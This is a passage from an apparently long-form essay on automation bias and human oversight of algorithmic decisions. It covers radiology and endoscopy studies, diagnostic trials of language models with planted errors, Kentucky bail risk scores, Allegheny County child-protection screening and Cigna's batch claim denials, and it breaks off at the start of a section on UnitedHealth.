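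| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists graded mammograms much more accurately than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced misgraded more than half. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right.

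These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers. They also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

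In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to have protected readers from the AI's mistakes, although each group had only three readers.

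### Cancers that the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested a commercial AI tool on ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without the tool and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, on the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, an increase in omission errors.

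False marks did not cause the same harm. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. A low score beside a mark may have reassured them about a worrying spot. In one normal mammogram that AuntMinnie shows, the three marks had scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers found it suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the tool.

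According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard. That may help with doubtful marks, but a cancer that the software misses has no mark and therefore no score.

The readers' eye movements changed only slightly on the missed cancers. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as some people in the later flight simulator research did with contradictory readings. But this was a pilot study, and the researchers had deliberately included many of the tool's errors in the test.

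### An aid that failed in stages

In November 2026 the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and then to 0%. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

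In the final stage the AI was always wrong, so a physician could be right only by rejecting its answer. The physicians rejected it more than half the time, yet most did not report that it had deteriorated. The researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw, which made this stage harder. Some of the fall in accuracy may have come from that mismatch rather than from deference to the AI.

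One group had to answer before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the final stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The result is surprising because answering first is a widely recommended safeguard, but one small trial does not settle the matter. Neely also notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that most real systems fail less abruptly.

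A gradual or constant failure may be even harder to notice. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to judge the model's overall performance.

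### A label that outweighed the evidence

Doctors may follow wrong advice because they have no good way to check it, so Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians evidence that the advice was wrong. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

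The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the right answer as the difference the drug made, in percentage points:

effectiveness = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the right answer was 50. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the right answer was 0.

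| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the error. Because they gave the drug to more of the high-sensitivity patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who compared only these recovery rates would have thought the AI was right.

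This cannot explain the second experiment, where the same share of patients recovered whether or not the physician treated them. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway, which should have raised doubts about the drug.

The physicians may have understood the question differently from the researchers. If they were rating how often treated patients recovered, the right answer would have been 70 for both groups in both experiments. Their ratings for the high-sensitivity group were close to that, but they rated the other group about 20 points lower.

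Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible for physicians who knew nothing about the disease and had been trained to follow established protocols. The experiments also did not include labels from a human expert, so the physicians might have trusted any label. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

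### Language models with planted errors

The first trials of language models in diagnosis raised the opposite concern, that doctors made too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

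Later trials found larger benefits. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) found that physicians in Pakistan trained to use large language models scored 71.4% with one and 42.6% without. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with the physician's. American physicians scored 85% when the model answered first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without the model. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the model's advice raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

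These trials used the models' own advice, which was mostly good. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bad advice by planting errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult the recommendations on six written cases, and for half of the physicians, the recommendations on three of those cases contained serious errors. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

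The recommendations were optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used them. The course evidently did not protect them fully. It may still have helped, but this is unknown because the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy on 72 trained physicians, using a newer version of ChatGPT and again planting errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing three other language models' confidence in its answer. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Doctors can evidently use a specific warning better than a general one, but this warning depended on other language models, so the light could be green if all four models made the same mistake.

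The doctor's answers may also influence the model's. Everett and colleagues compared the two sets of answers in a sample of cases. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. If a physician shares a diagnosis before asking the model for a second opinion, the model's agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

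Doctors may not be able to tell whether an AI's influence on them is good or bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers tried to distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They did little better than chance, which is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a comparison of all the notes would easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a wrong assessment.

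### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors who rely on an aid may also get worse at working without it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

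This detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, according to Sánchez. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected such experienced doctors to be less affected. Omer Ahmad, a doctor at University College London who was not involved in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*

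The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so a seasonal change or other trend could have produced the same result. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may also have differed in other ways between the two periods.

The researchers were also surprised that the fall was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates. Chance alone could produce that pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. But this effect would not explain why the overall rate fell.

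Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully without the software because they were used to it pointing out growths. That habit might be easy to reverse. Three months is too short to show whether the change lasts.

Hospitals also have to weigh the possible loss of skill against the software's benefit. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by finding more small adenomas. A hospital that always used the software could benefit overall despite some loss of skill. But patients would be worse off on days when the software was unavailable, or if the doctors moved to a hospital without it.

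### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can help doctors comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

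Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
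| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI. Screening with AI found the extra cancers without more false alarms, as measured by specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter here because they could include cancers that the AI rated as low risk and a single radiologist then missed. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the result met that test.

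Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists a reduction in interval cancers among its key takeaways. This overstates the result, because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference, and Gommers said the trial was too small to show superiority.

The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer. The results are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. The trial tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, so its results may not apply to a worse system or to less experienced radiologists.

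### How averages can improve while doctors miss the AI's errors

The Swedish and British findings are compatible. If an AI marks a share *a* of all cancers, its effect on the share that radiologists find is

change = a × gain on marked cancers − (1 − a) × loss on unmarked cancers

Suppose that an AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and that radiologists using it find 85% of the marked cancers instead of 75%. Their detection rate for the unmarked cancers falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. They find about 80 of the 100 cancers instead of 75, even though they miss about three unmarked cancers that they would have caught alone. At these detection rates, the AI improves the total as long as it marks more than about 76% of cancers.

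Doctors with similar overall accuracy can also differ widely in how often they are right when the AI is wrong. If the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had been right 95% of the time, and the radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, the inexperienced group would have graded 77% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 80%. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see little difference between the groups, although the very experienced group was more than twice as likely to be right when the suggestion was wrong.

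The patients an AI helps are often not the ones it harms, and a doctor who has missed a patient's cancer cannot defend the error by showing that the AI improves results on average. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. In September 2026 Daniel Sokol reported in the *BMJ* that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims identifying AI use as a possible factor.

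## Bail in Kentucky and child protection in Allegheny County: when people overrule the score

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a judge decides within 24 hours how that person can get out of jail. The judge can require the defendant to post money bail before leaving or set terms that require no payment. In June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, began requiring judges to consider a risk score first. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the law made terms that require no payment the default. Judges could still demand money, but they had to give a reason.

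Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, explains that court officers calculated the score even before the law, but judges were free to ignore it. The score came from a simple checklist. A defendant got seven points if another case was pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and two for having no verified local address. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk. An officer presented the case, and the judge had a few minutes to decide.

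Kentucky's prison and jail population had grown by 45% in ten years, and legislators hoped to save money by holding fewer people before trial. The law set no default decision for high scores, so judges who overrode a recommendation always made a harsher decision.

### The return to money bail

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared.

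The share of defendants who got out of jail at all rose much less. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase at 4 points, and would have expected 37 if judges had always followed the default. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some of the defendants spared money bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway, which would help explain why this increase was 4 points rather than 13. With more people released, missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased.

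Stevenson concluded that judges had gone back to their old habits. That is plausible, but the study compared Kentucky with itself over time, so other changes in the state could have contributed, such as the new scoring system that replaced the checklist in July 2013, in the middle of the decline. Some judges also doubted the score itself. One quoted by Albright found it hard to defer to "this mathematical model that I don't really understand all that well".

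### Different bail for the same score

Albright examined 383,080 initial bail decisions that 563 judges made about male defendants between 2009 and 2013. After the law took effect, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but the difference in override rates remained among defendants at the same risk level.

A later paper, Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated the law's effect on each group by using high-risk defendants for comparison, since they had no recommended default:

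effect = change in lenient bail at low and moderate scores − change in lenient bail at high scores

Lenient bail, meaning bail without payment, rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because of their higher scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

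Most of the racial gap in Albright's data comes from differences between judges. When the analysis allowed each judge to have their own response to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with many Black defendants had followed the default less often than judges with few. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges may read the words "moderate risk" differently depending on the defendant's race, which would be selective adherence, but that could explain only the smaller part of the gap.

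A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants with low scores, and its judge follows the lenient default for 60% of each group. Another county has 600 white and 400 Black defendants with low scores, and its judge follows the default for 30% of each group. Across both counties, 48% of the white defendants get lenient bail (720 of 1,500), but only 36% of the Black defendants do (180 of 500).

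In earlier slides, Albright did report a remaining gap for moderate-risk defendants who came before the same judge in the same month. In the later paper, which covers fewer cases, the gap within judges is about two points and could be due to chance. Stevenson likewise found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. There is therefore good evidence that the default helped white defendants more, but only weak evidence that individual judges applied it selectively by race. This distinction doesn't help a Black defendant in a county where the judge ignores the default, but it does affect the remedy, because training judges to notice their own prejudices would do little to close a gap between counties.

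It is uncertain why the judges responded so differently. Albright suggested that judges in larger counties, which have more Black residents, may be more experienced and less open to policy advice. The later paper suggests that the recommendation gave judges less protection from political criticism in racially mixed places.

### A recommendation as cover

Most Kentucky judges already used the score before 2011, so adding a recommendation gave them no new information. In a revised version of the 2024 paper, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendations alone still increased lenient bail by 30–40% in borderline cases, which suggests that judges responded to more than the information in them.

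To separate the recommendation from the score, Albright had to find out how many judges had been using the score beforehand. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so a jump in lenient bail at the boundary between them must come from the risk label. The jump was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it. If every judge considered the label once the law required it, then

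share of cases in which judges already used the label = 6.7 ÷ 8.3 = 0.81

Defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors provide another check, because judges can tell they are low risk without a checklist. The share of this group given lenient bail rose by 14–15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that recommendations partly protect judges from the consequences of their mistakes. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge can expect to be blamed if a defendant they release goes on to hurt someone. If the legislature recommended the release, it takes some of that blame.

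Nobody measured the judges' fear of blame, though, and the law also required them to justify any departure from the default. That extra work could have produced much of the same effect, as it did when Beck and colleagues made an AI's suggestions more work to correct. Either way, judges seem to have responded more to incentives than to trust in a machine. This would explain why they followed the default more than they had followed the score alone, yet still overrode it most of the time.

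### A randomised trial with judges

The Kentucky studies have to infer what judges would have done without the law. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether a judge received a defendant's Public Safety Assessment. This widely used score adds up points for nine risk factors and comes with a recommendation. In a 2023 paper based on preliminary data, they found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did after release. There were some signs that it made decisions milder for women and stricter for men it classed as risky. It had little effect on racial differences.

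This is the most direct evidence available on whether a score changes judges' decisions, but it comes from one county. Judges who saw scores in some cases may also have applied what they learned to cases where they saw none, which would make the measured effect too small.

Scores can also have large effects on individuals even when their average effect is near zero. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges varied widely in their use of the scores and were divided in their attitudes towards them.

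Some overrides in Virginia were deliberate. Judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who disregards a high score for this reason may understand the prediction but disagree that it should determine the sentence.

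### Advice that fits a stereotype

Court records seldom show whether a decision-maker would have treated the same advice differently for someone from another group. Researchers can test this in an experiment by changing only the person's name. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments they had run in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

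| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Selective adherence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The first result, which both later experiments repeated, shows only that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They might have relied too much on both, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's description of the result as a failure to find automation bias is too broad. The flight simulator experiments compared people with an aid to people without one, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

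The second experiment, the one in Romeo and Conti's review, found selective adherence against teachers with Moroccan-sounding names. The effect was much the same whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, so selective adherence is not limited to algorithmic advice. It may not always be a response to advice, either, because a participant who already wanted to dismiss the minority teacher could have used the prediction as an excuse and produced the same pattern.

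The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. They could also differ from the general public in other ways, or could have guessed what the experiment was about and answered carefully. The positive result in the second experiment might also have been due to chance. Repeating the third experiment with officials in a country that had no such scandal would help separate these explanations.

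### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

The best evidence that staff can overrule a machine when it is wrong comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People call the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and screeners decide which reports to investigate. In 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20 according to the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report with one of the highest scores uninvestigated.

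A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and used the fault as a natural experiment. If the screeners had relied only on the score in front of them, the correct score would have made no further difference:

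P(investigate | shown score, correct score) = P(investigate | shown score)

Although the screeners could not see the error, they were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

Screeners who ignored the tool completely would also have passed this test, so De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool. They found that decisions had changed. The screeners were using the scores without following them blindly.

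The screeners had information besides the score. They had spoken to the callers, whose allegations the tool did not take into account, and they could look up a family's history in the county's records. The Dutch benefits caseworkers had much less information. The Allegheny screeners probably overruled the score because some children seemed to be in more or less danger than it suggested, not because they realised the software was faulty.

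The fault was also relatively easy to catch. It distorted only some scores, so a wrong score could look out of place beside the facts of the case. A poorly chosen label would distort scores consistently, and screeners might come to regard the result as normal.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues later examined four years of screening decisions to see whether the overrides affected racial gaps. In their 2022 paper, they estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

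The county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, because neither figure shows which families needed an investigation. The tool predicted removal from the home, which caseworkers and courts decide, so its predictions may reflect their biases. But the result contradicts the common assumption that human discretion brings prejudice back into decisions. Overriding the score narrowed the racial gap in Allegheny County, although overriding the default widened it in Kentucky.

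The two jobs differed in ways that may explain this. Allegheny screeners often knew something important that the score left out, and they could depart from the score in either direction. Kentucky judges had a few minutes to decide and could depart from the default only by being harsher. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

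The Allegheny screeners had extra information, but whether people correct an error can also depend on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that had already received 5 out of 10. They told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI had.

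The mark was always wrong. The work contained five answers, and a list stated which were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was, so the fair mark was 2. Each teacher saw one version and then gave a mark of their own. Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either version.

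| Version | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The paper reports a gap 22% (0.30 points) larger after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. Without this adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as in the harsh version.

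The students could lose marks because of a label, but the influence of the first mark was a larger problem. Even when that mark supposedly came from a colleague rather than a machine, teachers on average ended up well short of the fair mark, although they had the correct answers in front of them. This looks like anchoring.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed competent, so teachers let its marks stand. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked teachers what they thought of the grader only after the teachers had given their own marks. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI below the human colleague on ability in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

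Deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but there was no sign that familiarity with technology reduced deference. In Romeo and Conti's review, however, the people who knew most about AI struck the best balance. People may feel confident with technology without knowing where AI goes wrong.

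The task was unusually easy, since the teachers only had to count correct answers. They also had little incentive to be careful, because the reward for completing the survey was a 50-cent donation to charity. Real grading is more ambiguous, which could make teachers rely more on an AI's mark or trust their own judgement instead.

### Aversion and deference in one office

Overall, the Greek teachers did not like the idea of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let an AI grade at −1.0 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. Many worried that it would overlook illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. Yet they were more likely to leave its harsh marks in place.

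Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes. Many then chose the human even when they had seen the algorithm do better. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That is an argument for letting staff override a score, although their changes may also make good forecasts worse.

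People can give a machine's advice too little weight and also misjudge how much new information it adds. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions, but they also treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds of a disease by four, and the AI's prediction does the same. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 16. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds very little. A radiologist could therefore give the AI too little weight when it had detected something new, and too much when its prediction was based on what the radiologist had already seen.

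The same judge can also treat scores differently depending on how serious the charges are. techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) reports on interviews by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, who later published *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). Judges tended to defer to scores when the charges were minor and to distrust them when the charges were grave. This is partly reasonable, since serious cases deserve a closer look, but most cases are minor, so an error in the score could affect many people before a judge questioned it.

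Interviews with frontline officials give a more favourable picture. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that most officials combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. These accounts show how officials think they work, but they probably understate deference, because people in Glickman and Sharot's experiments were poor judges of how much a program had influenced them.

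An organisation that tracks only its overall override rate can easily miss these differences. Suppose three caseworkers each handle 100 files, half from group A and half from group B, and the machine recommends approving all of them. The first never overrides a recommendation. The second dislikes the tool and overrides 60% of its recommendations in both groups. The third overrides 10% of the recommendations for group A and 50% of those for group B.

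| Caseworker | Overrides, group A | Overrides, group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the tool | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
| Distrusts the tool | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Follows it selectively | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| Office | 35 of 150 | 55 of 150 | 90 of 300 |

The office's 30% override rate and the 13-point gap between the groups don't show how each caseworker uses the recommendations. The manager would have to break the figures down by both caseworker and group to see that only the third caseworker treats the two groups differently. The first needs a reason to check the recommendations, and the second needs a reason to trust the good ones. Without that breakdown, the manager might take the override rate as a sign that staff are thinking for themselves, or respond to the gap by sending everyone on a course about prejudice.

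## Health insurance denials signed by doctors who did not open the file

A reviewer who never overrides a machine may trust it too much, or may have no real chance to disagree. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, is the clearest example of the second problem. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had signed hundreds of thousands of rejections without opening the patients' files. The reporters used internal documents and interviews with former employees, several of whom spoke anonymously.

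### How PxDx worked

Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company drew up a list of the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses. Software marked a claim for rejection if the treatment did not match the diagnosis on the list. Medical directors, the doctors Cigna employed to review claims, then signed the rejections in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told reporters.

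Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

The average doesn't rule out a few careful reviews, but the doctors had hardly any time for them. Spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have used up all 100 hours.

One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor working full time on nothing else, for about 340 hours, would have had ten seconds per claim. Spending five minutes on each claim would have required about 30 full-time doctors over the same period.

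Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That is true of the treatment already given, but the patient could still get the bill and might hesitate to have the next test.

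### Who gains when few patients appeal

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. An ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so for small claims it was cheaper to pay the bill.

A Cigna presentation from 2014 shows how PxDx changed this. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it later did. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. An individual review would have cost more than that, so these denials made financial sense only if nobody reviewed them properly.

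The savings also depended on how many patients appealed:

share of the saving kept = 1 − (share of denials appealed × share of appeals won)

Cigna expected appeals against 5% of PxDx denials. ProPublica does not report how many of these succeeded, but it cites figures from a congressional committee looking into PxDx for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. If PxDx appeals succeeded equally often, Cigna would keep 96% of the money it had refused to pay. If every patient appealed with the same success, it would keep 20%.

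Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care, because costs fall. That may be true of correct denials, but when a denial is wrong and the patient does not appeal, the insurer or the employer funding the plan saves money at the patient's expense.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients have van Terheyden's medical knowledge or would persist that long over $350.

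### UnitedHealth's estimate of a patient's recovery

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the software compares the patient with a database of about six million others. Potter, a former Cigna executive, is now a prominent critic of the industry.

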